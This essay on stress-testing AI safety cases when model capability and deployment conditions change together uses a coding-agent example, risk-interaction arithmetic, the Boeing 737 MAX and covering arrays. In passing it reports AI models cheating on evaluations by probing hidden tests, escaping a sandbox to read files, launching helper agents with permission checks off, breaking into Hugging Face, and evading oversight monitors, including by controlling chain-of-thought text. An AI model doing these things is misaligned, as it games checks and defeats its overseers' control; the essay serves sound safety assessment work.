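# Stress-testing AI safety cases when capability and deployment conditions change together

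## Safety cases and the conditions they depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. Every safety case holds only for a particular operating context, which consists of the model version, its users, tools and safeguards, and its surroundings. Stress-testing a safety case means changing the operating context, on paper or in an experiment, and working out whether the argument still holds. This is hardest for a joint shift, in which the model's capability changes together with one or more of the conditions around it. Joint shifts are common because a developer with a stronger model will often want to give it more tools and more users in the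 same release.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their wider spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following fixed design rules was enough to make a plant safe. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the method from 2024 on, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

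### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case, that means a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. Evidence, such as test results or expert reports, sits at the bottom of the hierarchy. The scope describes the system and its setting and lists the assumptions under which everything else holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

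A safety case therefore needs more than good test results. It also needs an explanation of why the results bear on the claim, and most of the assumptions are in that explanation.

The top claim in Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. This claim follows if two premises hold. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence for the second premise is the model's performance on a set of stand-in tasks.

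Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, searched this argument for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. They found one for the stealth requirement in a 2012 incident at the trading firm Knight Capital. The firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost it over $460 million. The loss resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks, with no concealment involved, so a model with that access could presumably do similar damage without stealth. The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim about the test tasks but only weakly supported the claim about real deployment.

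The reviewers' complaints about scope matter even more for stress-testing. They could not establish whether "the model" included its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated calls or other agents. They also could not tell which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, under what oversight, or for how long the case was meant to hold. They add that such a case relies on the model lacking certain capabilities, many of which a developer works hard to create, so the case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

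 Nobody can tell when a change has carried the system off it.

### Three kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer can make by why harm would not occur: the system cannot cause it, safeguards prevent it, or the system will not try to cause it. The paper adds deference to trusted AI advisers as an option for much more powerful systems.

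An inability argument, in the strict sense, covers every setting in which the system could realistically end up, even an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways of causing the harm and designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to do. The developer then trains the model specifically on the proxy tasks. If the model still fails, it presumably cannot carry out the plans either. The argument depends on the model's level of capability, which can rise after its original training. A clever scaffold or some extra fine-tuning may enable a model to do what it could not do in the test.

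In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of argument to stop being viable for the most capable systems, which may happen soon. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in July 2026 when breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause the harm if nothing restrained it, but argues that safeguards do restrain it and that neither the system nor its users can get round them. This argument can fail if someone removes or weakens a safeguard, or if the model becomes able to evade a safeguard that hasn't changed. A developer that only checks whether its monitoring is still switched on will miss the second problem.

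Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that the DeepMind safety case, a control argument that relied on oversight inside Google, is easy to mistake for an inability argument. They tried to reuse it for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent. RobotCorp could acquire the model but would not have Google's oversight, so the claim did not carry over.

In the remaining kind of argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. The developer tests behaviour in many circumstances and argues that it will stay the same in use, which depends on use resembling the tests. Use may differ simply because the public will collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's training to refuse) than any team of evaluators can.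 Access to tools can also make use differ from the tests. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in a plain chatbot setting, but unsafe behaviour in scenarios that combined ambiguity, pressure for results and the authority to act. The chatbot results would therefore have been a poor basis for approving the agent, although the scenarios were deliberately extreme and their violation rates are little guide to everyday use.

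### A coding agent and its successor

Suppose a developer has built an agent that writes and tests software. The developer has vetted 50 firms and approved the agent for use by them. The agent has no internet access, and an engineer at the firm using it reviews every change before it takes effect. The top claim of the safety case is that, when used this way over the next six months, the agent has a chance below 1 in 10,000 of causing a death or a loss of more than $10 million. That number is arbitrary. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set a similar target for RobotCorp over three months, and list among its open defeaters that nobody had derived the number.

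Five claims support the top one.

| Name | Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent cannot break into well-defended computer systems, even if a user asks it to | Tests on hacking tasks, with the best scaffold the developer could build | The model and scaffold in use are no more capable than those in the tests |
| Users | Nobody with access is likely to attempt serious misuse | Checks on the 50 firms and their staff | The developer knows who uses the agent and can cut off any account |
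| Isolation | The agent cannot reach computers outside its own environment | Failed attempts by security staff to break out | There is no internet connection, and the agent is no better at breaking out than the staff were |
| Review | Engineers catch harmful changes before they take effect | A trial in which engineers searched for planted faults | Engineers read every change as carefully as in the trial, and real faults are no harder to spot |
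| Conduct | The agent does not take harmful actions unprompted | Its behaviour in simulated work | Real work resembles the simulation, and the agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it |

The Capability claim is an inability argument, the Conduct claim is a trustworthiness argument, and the other three are control arguments. The claims support each other. A malicious outsider would need an account, an agent good enough to help and a way to reach the victim. An unprompted harmful change to a firm's software would have to get past the reviewing engineer. But relying on this mutual support means assuming that the claims will not all fail at once for the same reason, and the table does not list that assumption.

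The developer now plans a successor that will run on a stronger model, have internet access, and be open to anyone who signs up. Engineers will review only a sample of its changes. Public release invalidates the assumption under Users, sampling invalidates the one under Review, and internet access invalidates half of the one under Isolation. The stronger model puts Capability and Conduct in doubt. It also weakens what is left of Isolation and Review, because the developer gathered the evidence for both with a weaker agent in mind.

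Existing proposals handle change in two ways. In the RobotCorp case of Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, the claim about code review applies to one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. After an update to any of these, the agent may propose code changes but not merge them until the firm has validated the new configuration. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a margin built in. It allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompting, and for some further training. The developer must write a new case once the system has used up that margin. The margin covers only changes in capability, and they hold access and monitoring fixed.

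Under either approach the coding agent's old case would lapse, as it should. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems, where retraining or wider access to tools invalidates earlier evidence. But knowing that the case has lapsed is less useful to the developer than knowing which of the five claims it could still defend for the successor and what would have to replace the others. The developer would want to work that out before promising customers a launch date.

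### Evaluation, red-teaming and stress-testing

In an evaluation, the developer measures the system, for example by giving the coding agent a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Red-teamers attack the system. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

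A stress test of the safety case examines the argument itself. The developer picks a scenario, which is a specified combination of changed conditions, and checks for each claim whether the evidence still bears on it and whether the supporting claims still add up to the top-level claim. Even if the coding agent scored zero on every hacking task and withstood every red-teamer, its safety case could still fail for the planned successor, because both results describe a weaker agent in a closed setting. Where the developer cannot tell from the argument whether a claim would survive, they have to run a new evaluation or attack under the changed conditions.

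The field uses "stress test" more loosely than this. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance* applies the term to hard scenarios that researchers put to the agent itself. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe red-teaming a safety case, in which a red team either returns the document to its writer with objections or passes it on to the decision-maker. That comes close to a stress test, but the red team can do its job while taking the operating context as given. The Knight Capital objection is of this kind, because it would count against the DeepMind case even if the model and its setting never changed.

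Searches of the research literature up to November 2026 found no standard procedure for stress-testing an AI safety case against joint shifts in capability and deployment conditions, though some recent work comes close. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that ties each piece of evidence to one deployment and one test suite and allows no transfer between deployments. Such a ledger would show the developer of the coding agent how much of its evidence applies only to the deployment at the 50 firms, but it would not help the developer choose which futures to test. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls for safety arguments for agents to track changed assumptions and events that invalidate them, because agents can alter the system through the code they generate and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence about it. Buhl,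 Hilton and colleagues at AISI list how far arguments and evaluations generalise as one of the field's unsolved problems. A procedure may yet come from industry. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

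## How capability, users, tools and surroundings change together

The coding agent's planned successor differs from the original in its capability, users, tools and surroundings. "Surroundings" covers everything else, namely the safeguards on the model, the people who check its work and the state of the outside world. To stress-test the old safety case against the new plan, the developer has to say how much each of the four changes. That can be hard even for capability, which researchers measure more than the other three.

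### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises a model's capability as a time horizon. It times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates the human completion time at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts removed all the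 data for several informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. If a developer wants to know whether a model can do a week of honest software work, cheating should count as failure. But the coding agent's Capability claim is about hacking, and a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some of that skill. Scoring the break-in as a failure would make the inability argument look stronger than it is.

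Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on these models, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So progress on tasks that a computer can mark may be a poor guide to progress on work that needs judgment.

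A realistic model upgrade in 2026 can greatly improve one skill while barely changing a related one. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences absent, and asked them to write working attacks based on the crashes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5.1 in 245. In a separate test on open-source software, the two models found flaws about equally often (79.4% and 78.7% of trials), but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. If the coding agent's developer had tested only for finding flaws, they would have seen almost no change from an upgrade like this one.

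### Users

A developer can count accounts, check identities and watch for suspicious requests, but it cannot measure users' intent. A claim about users therefore depends on the checks between the public and the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so comparing them shows how much those checks matter. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. In Fable, a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes anything related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request. This happened so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that the company considers Fable no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8.

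A safety case would have to defend the classifiers for Fable and the vetting for Mythos. The same hacking scores, which Anthropic obtained with the safeguards off, apply to both models. They show the capability available to a Mythos user, or to a member of the public who defeated Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that it rated critical, meaning very useful to attackers, easy to find and use, and effective across many tasks, though it does not expect the classifiers to be perfect.

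OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Ordinary access began two days later with a limited set of business customers, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that the version for these customers would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks.

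"Only vetted users have full access" could stay true even as the group of users changes greatly. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland to the organisations with access to its cyber models. Even if these are all excellent users, checks on a first group of testers are weak evidence about a programme with thousands of members.

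More users can also cancel out a better safeguard. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If Astra attracted more than five times as many such attempts as Sol, more would get past its refusals, and each would reach a stronger model. This is only a rough guide, because real attacks differ from the tests and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals.

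### Tools

Tool access has no natural unit of measurement. A developer can list what the agent may do, such as run code, reach the internet, use passwords, start other agents and keep working for six hours. But the number of items on the list is a poor measure, since internet access alone could matter more than twenty office applications.

Findings about capability often depend on assumptions about the model's tools. OpenAI says Astra has its most serious hacking abilities "with the right tools and access". In an earlier report, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors partly because it involved no risk-critical changes to affordances (what a model's environment allows it to do). If a developer connected the same model to new systems, METR's measurements would still be correct, but one of its reasons for calling the model low-risk would no longer hold.

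Internet access would undermine the coding agent's Isolation claim. It would also weaken the Conduct claim, because the developer saw the agent behave well in a simulation that gave it fewer ways to behave badly. OpenAI had to make similar distinctions among its own work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, restored a more limited way to run code, and then, OpenAI says, reviewed each workload individually.

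A model's tool list shows only the access its developer granted. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. In very rare cases during internal use, the model also started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. As models become more capable, their official permissions may become a less reliable guide to what they can reach.

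### Surroundings

Some of the surroundings are easy to test, as with the planted faults in the coding agent's review trial. A developer can also ask a model to secretly do something forbidden and count how often the monitor misses it, though the result holds only for that pairing of model and monitor.

Both the model and its monitor changed between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. The newer model did 1.6 to 2.1 times better at LinuxArena, a test of completing covert tasks undetected, and Anthropic had by then moved its main offline monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview got past the older monitor in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 got past the newer one in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned in writing first, and in 22% when it did not. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview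 had been at release. The figures support that conclusion when the model reasoned in writing, but without written reasoning the stronger monitor did not fully offset the model's improvement.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in Astra. As one of its safeguards, OpenAI monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often, so the overall risk may well have fallen, but the evidence for this safeguard is weaker than it was.

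The outside world changes too, sometimes in the developer's favour. OpenAI's next cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and The Vanguard USA reports that its owners have patched them. According to the same article, security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. A hacking test from six months ago does not reflect the software that attackers now face or the other models they could use.

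### Why the changes tend to come together

A more capable model can finish longer tasks, so customers give it longer tasks and the tools to do them. It produces more work than its reviewers can read and makes fewer obvious mistakes, so they check less of it. It also attracts more users, some of them malicious. The coding agent's developer probably made all its changes in one release for reasons like these. These are reasons to expect capability and deployment conditions to change together, but the strength of the correlation across the industry is an open question.

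Capabilities also rise together. The same round of training may make a model better at writing software, attacking computers and avoiding detection, and Mythos 5.1 improved at all three. A developer who tests the effect of better hacking but assumes the model is no better at avoiding detection may be testing a scenario that isn't very likely.

But some conditions become safer as models become more capable, because developers tighten safeguards on more dangerous models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. It also added monitoring to all external uses of the model that involve tools. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in its classifiers because the model was better at hacking, but it also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, reasoning that this helps defenders more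 than attackers. A scenario in which every condition gets worse at once can therefore be as unrealistic as one in which only a single condition changes, and choosing plausible combinations requires separate methods.

The correlation greatly affects how seriously a developer should take a joint shift. Suppose that open sign-up, internet access and sampled review each have a 20% chance of being introduced within a year. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8%, and the developer might reasonably ignore it. If a single launch decision introduces all three together, the chance is 20%.

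### Calculating the effect of a joint change

The interaction of two changes is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. Write R for the risk under given conditions:

Interaction = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

The last term keeps the formula from subtracting the original risk twice, since each of the two single-change figures includes that risk.

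In a hypothetical case, attackers try to misuse an agent 1,000 times a year. Each attempt has a 0.001 chance of passing the safeguards, and an attempt that passes has a 0.01 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, below the developer's limit of 0.2. Then open sign-up raises the number of attempts fivefold, weaker monitoring makes passing the safeguards four times as likely, and a stronger model triples the chance that an attempt succeeds once past them.

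| What changes | Calculation | Successful attacks expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attempts | 0.01 × 5 | 0.05 |
| Passing safeguards | 0.01 × 4 | 0.04 |
| Success | 0.01 × 3 | 0.03 |
| Attempts and passing | 0.01 × 5 × 4 | 0.20 |
| Attempts and success | 0.01 × 5 × 3 | 0.15 |
| Passing and success | 0.01 × 4 × 3 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.01 × 5 × 4 × 3 | 0.60 |

A developer who tested each change separately would find every result well within the limit of 0.20. Adding the three increases to the original risk gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10, half the limit. The actual joint risk is 0.60, three times the limit. Testing every pair would also have missed the problem, although the changes in attempts and passing together bring the risk to exactly 0.20. The interaction for that pair is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.12, which is more than the two separate increases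 combined.

The interaction arises here because the risk is a product, and a product grows quickly when several of its factors rise. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the interaction disappears: log 0.20 − log 0.05 − log 0.04 + log 0.01 = 0. Whether two changes "interact" therefore depends partly on the scale. A developer who wants to know whether the risk is below the limit should use the ordinary scale, because harm depends on the number of attacks, not its logarithm.

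The logarithmic scale is better for checking whether the risk model is right. If the developer could observe the joint risk and found 1.2 a year, higher than the 0.60 that multiplication predicts, the difference would suggest that the factors depend on each other or that the structure has changed, but it would not show which. The stronger model might also help attackers get past the safeguards, so that one change has moved two factors. Or internet access might have opened a route that bypasses the safeguards, in which case the formula is out of date.

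In practice nobody can observe a rate of one attack per century, so developers have to look for such departures in tests where the events are common. Experiments that pair several models with several scaffolds can reveal them. Anthropic's monitoring figures compare the old model under the old monitor with the new model under the new one. That shows whether protection got better or worse overall, but calculating the interaction would also require results for the old model under the new monitor and the new model under the old one.

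### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing changed several things together in the 737 MAX, and the safety assessment did not keep up, which contributed to two crashes. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing used a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

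In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests revealed a handling problem at low speed as well, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016. The stabiliser has less effect at those speeds, so Boeing raised its maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, since g-forces are low in slow flight, which meant that a faulty reading from a single angle sensor could now trigger MCAS.

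Each change would presumably have been less dangerous without the others. With the old limit of 0.6 degrees, a false activation at low speed would have been much easier to correct. A large movement would have needed a high-speed manoeuvre as well as a bad sensor under the old activation conditions. Together, the changes let one broken sensor force the nose down hard shortly after take-off, and again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died.

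The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. In a report the same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause this. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that crews would respond quickly and correctly, but it had not tested this with the other alarms that such a failure sets off.

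According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been redesigned, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft said they were unaware of the change.

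## Choosing the scenarios

Any stress test covers only a few of the possible combinations of changed conditions, so its result depends heavily on which ones the developer picks. For example, Boeing's simulator test of a false MCAS activation left out the failed sensor and its alarms.

Choosing the scenarios takes five steps. The developer lists the safety case's assumptions, turns them into variables, sets levels for each variable, chooses combinations of levels, and decides what will count as failure before running any test. No developer appears to have tried all five steps together on an AI safety case. The methods for the individual steps come from statistics, software testing, banking and nuclear power.

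### From assumptions to variables

The coding agent's developer has written down the assumptions under each of the five supporting claims, but their table leaves out the assumption that the claims will not all fail at once for the same reason. They should add it, because an assumption that nobody writes down cannot become part of a scenario. To find missing assumptions, it helps to ask people outside the team, or to trace what controls each part of the system and how that control could fail.

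The developer turns an assumption into a variable by replacing it with something that can take several values. For example, "engineers read every change" becomes the share of changes that engineers read. Four of the five claims depend on the strength of the model, which should be a single variable so that a scenario with a stronger model calls all four into question. The Conduct claim needs no variable of its own because its assumption that real work resembles the simulation becomes less credible as the other variables change.

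The levels should include present conditions, planned conditions and something beyond the plan. Three levels are better than two because they can show whether the effect speeds up or reverses, as well as whether a change makes a difference.

| Variable | Present level | Middle level | Furthest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Current | Successor | Successor with a year of better scaffolds |
| Users | 50 vetted firms | Customers who prove their identity | Anyone who signs up |
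| Internet | None | Approved sites | Unrestricted |
| Review | Every change | A sample | None |

The planned release combines the successor, anyone who signs up, unrestricted internet and sampled review.

The failure criterion is harder to set because the chance of harm in the top claim is too small for any test to observe. Each supporting claim therefore needs its own criterion. The developer might decide that Review fails if engineers catch fewer than 90% of planted faults, and that Isolation fails unless tests can rule out an escape rate of 1% per attempt. If the escape rate were 1%, the chance of no escapes in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 attempts without an escape would rule out that rate with roughly 95% confidence.

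These thresholds are only examples, and the developer would have to show that together they support the top claim. The developer should set the thresholds before the tests, because a developer with a launch date who has already seen engineers catch 87% of the faults will find it easy to believe that 85% is enough.

The criterion also determines how many attempts each scenario requires. Four variables at three levels each give 81 combinations, so testing Isolation in all of them would take 24,300 attempts.

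### Changing one condition at a time

The obvious way to reduce the number of runs is to start from the present conditions and change one variable at a time. For the coding agent, this takes one run for the present conditions and two for each of the four variables, or nine in total. The results are also easy to interpret, because if the agent fails after a single change, the developer knows which change caused the failure.

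*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) describes changing one input at a time as the most popular way to test how a mathematical model responds to its inputs, and gives a geometric proof that this method is inefficient. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, so that all the possible combinations form a cube with sides of length 1. Testing usually starts at the centre of the cube, where every input is 0.5. Changing one input moves the test point straight towards a face, by at most 0.5. Every test point therefore lies inside the ball that just touches the faces, and the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, lie outside it.

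With two inputs, the "ball" is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With three, it fills 52% of the cube. The share falls to 31% for four inputs and 0.25% for ten, because each added input puts more of the cube's volume in corners outside the ball. Saltelli (2016) describes the ten-input case as total blindness about what the model does when its inputs vary freely, and recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible across the space.

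The percentages measure volume, though, not how much of the danger lies in the corners. Changing one thing at a time is a poor method for safety cases because risks often multiply, as they did in the hypothetical misuse calculation. It would be enough if the effects of separate changes simply added up.

The coding agent is also worse placed than the models in the proof. It starts at the corner of the cube where every condition is at its safest, and the planned release is close to the opposite corner. None of the nine single-change runs comes near the planned release.

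### Covering arrays

Software testers have a better use for nine runs. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two variables (or any three, or more) at least once. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair of variables has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, so there are 54 pairs to cover. A single run covers six of them. Nine well-chosen runs can therefore cover all 54 without repeating any:

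| Run | Model | Users | Internet | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | 50 firms | None | Every change |
| 2 | Current | Proven identity | Approved sites | Sample |
| 3 | Current | Anyone | Unrestricted | None |
| 4 | Successor | 50 firms | Approved sites | None |
| 5 | Successor | Proven identity | Unrestricted | Every change |
| 6 | Successor | Anyone | None | Sample |
| 7 | Successor, better scaffolds | 50 firms | Unrestricted | Sample |
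| 8 | Successor, better scaffolds | Proven identity | None | None |
| 9 | Successor, better scaffolds | Anyone | Approved sites | Every change |

Changing one variable at a time also takes nine runs but covers only 30 of the 54 pairs, missing all 24 in which both conditions have changed. Covering every combination of three variables takes 27 runs, a third of the full 81.

None of the nine runs has all four conditions of the planned release, although each of the six pairs of those conditions appears in at least one of runs 3, 5, 6 and 7. The developer has to add the planned release by hand. They would also need further runs to find the cause of any failure or to calculate an interaction.

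The argument for stopping at pairs or triples is based on evidence about how software fails. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a program that failed only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every pair of settings would have found the fault.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions usually combine to trigger a fault. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger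 more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective for the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it caught over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interface.

*Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, extends the finding to thousands of reported failures, which involved at most six variables. Another NIST page, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, adds that covering arrays cannot guarantee finding every defect.

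AI agents may not fail in the same way, for several reasons. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and an agent that works for hours depends heavily on that order. An agent may also behave differently in two identical runs, so a single run gives little evidence about how it handles a combination of conditions. Finally, attackers look for combinations that cause failures. A fault that needs seven conditions might never affect ordinary users of a browser, but someone who wants to misuse an agent will try to arrange all seven.

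A software bug is typically faulty code that runs only when a few specific conditions hold. The risk in a safety case can instead build up gradually, with each changed condition multiplying it a little further. There is then no reason to expect failures to involve at most six conditions, and every pair of changes can pass testing even when all the changes together put the risk far over the limit.

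The evidence probably carries over best to the ordinary software around the model, such as its permissions and its sandbox. Covering arrays are good at finding faults like a sandbox that leaks only when internet access and a particular tool are switched on together. For the model's own behaviour, covering arrays are an easy way to spread out a small number of tests, but they give little assurance about the untested combinations.

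Single changes still matter. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket required only one unusual condition, a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4. That velocity caused a number conversion in the software to fail.

### Plausible and severe scenarios

A covering array treats all combinations alike, although some are much more likely than others. Banks have faced this problem for longer, because their regulators require stress scenarios that are both severe and plausible. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes a way to trade off severity against plausibility.

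They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a scenario from the expected case, adjusted for how much each variable usually varies and how the variables move together. If r is the list of values in the scenario, μ the list of expected values and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the distance is

d = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

A larger distance means a less plausible scenario. For two variables x and y, measured in standard deviations from their expected values and with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

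d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the number of changes the coding agent proposes each day has a correlation of 0.8 with the share that nobody reads, because busy engineers skip more.

| Scenario | x | y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
| Output rises, unread share stays as expected | 2 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Output rises, unread share falls | 2 | −2 | 6.32 |

A scenario in which only the agent's output rises is less plausible than one in which the quality of code review also changes, because the first assumes that engineers read far more code than before with the same care.

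Breuer and colleagues also prove that, when a scenario fixes only some of the variables, the most plausible choice is to set the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. In the example, if x is 2, the expected y is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the distance falls to 2.00. So even a test of a single variable should let the correlated variables move with it.

To find severe scenarios, they set a maximum distance and search all the scenarios within it for the one with the worst expected result. They tried this on a portfolio of 100 loans worth €1 million in total. For comparison, they hand-picked a scenario in which GDP falls by 3%, which is very extreme, with a distance of 5.42. When the loans were in Swiss francs and the borrowers had the weaker of two credit ratings, this scenario reduced the bank's expected profit only from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced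 a loss of €98,101. The danger came from the exchange rate, since a stronger franc would leave borrowers owing more than they could pay, and the test based on GDP largely missed it.

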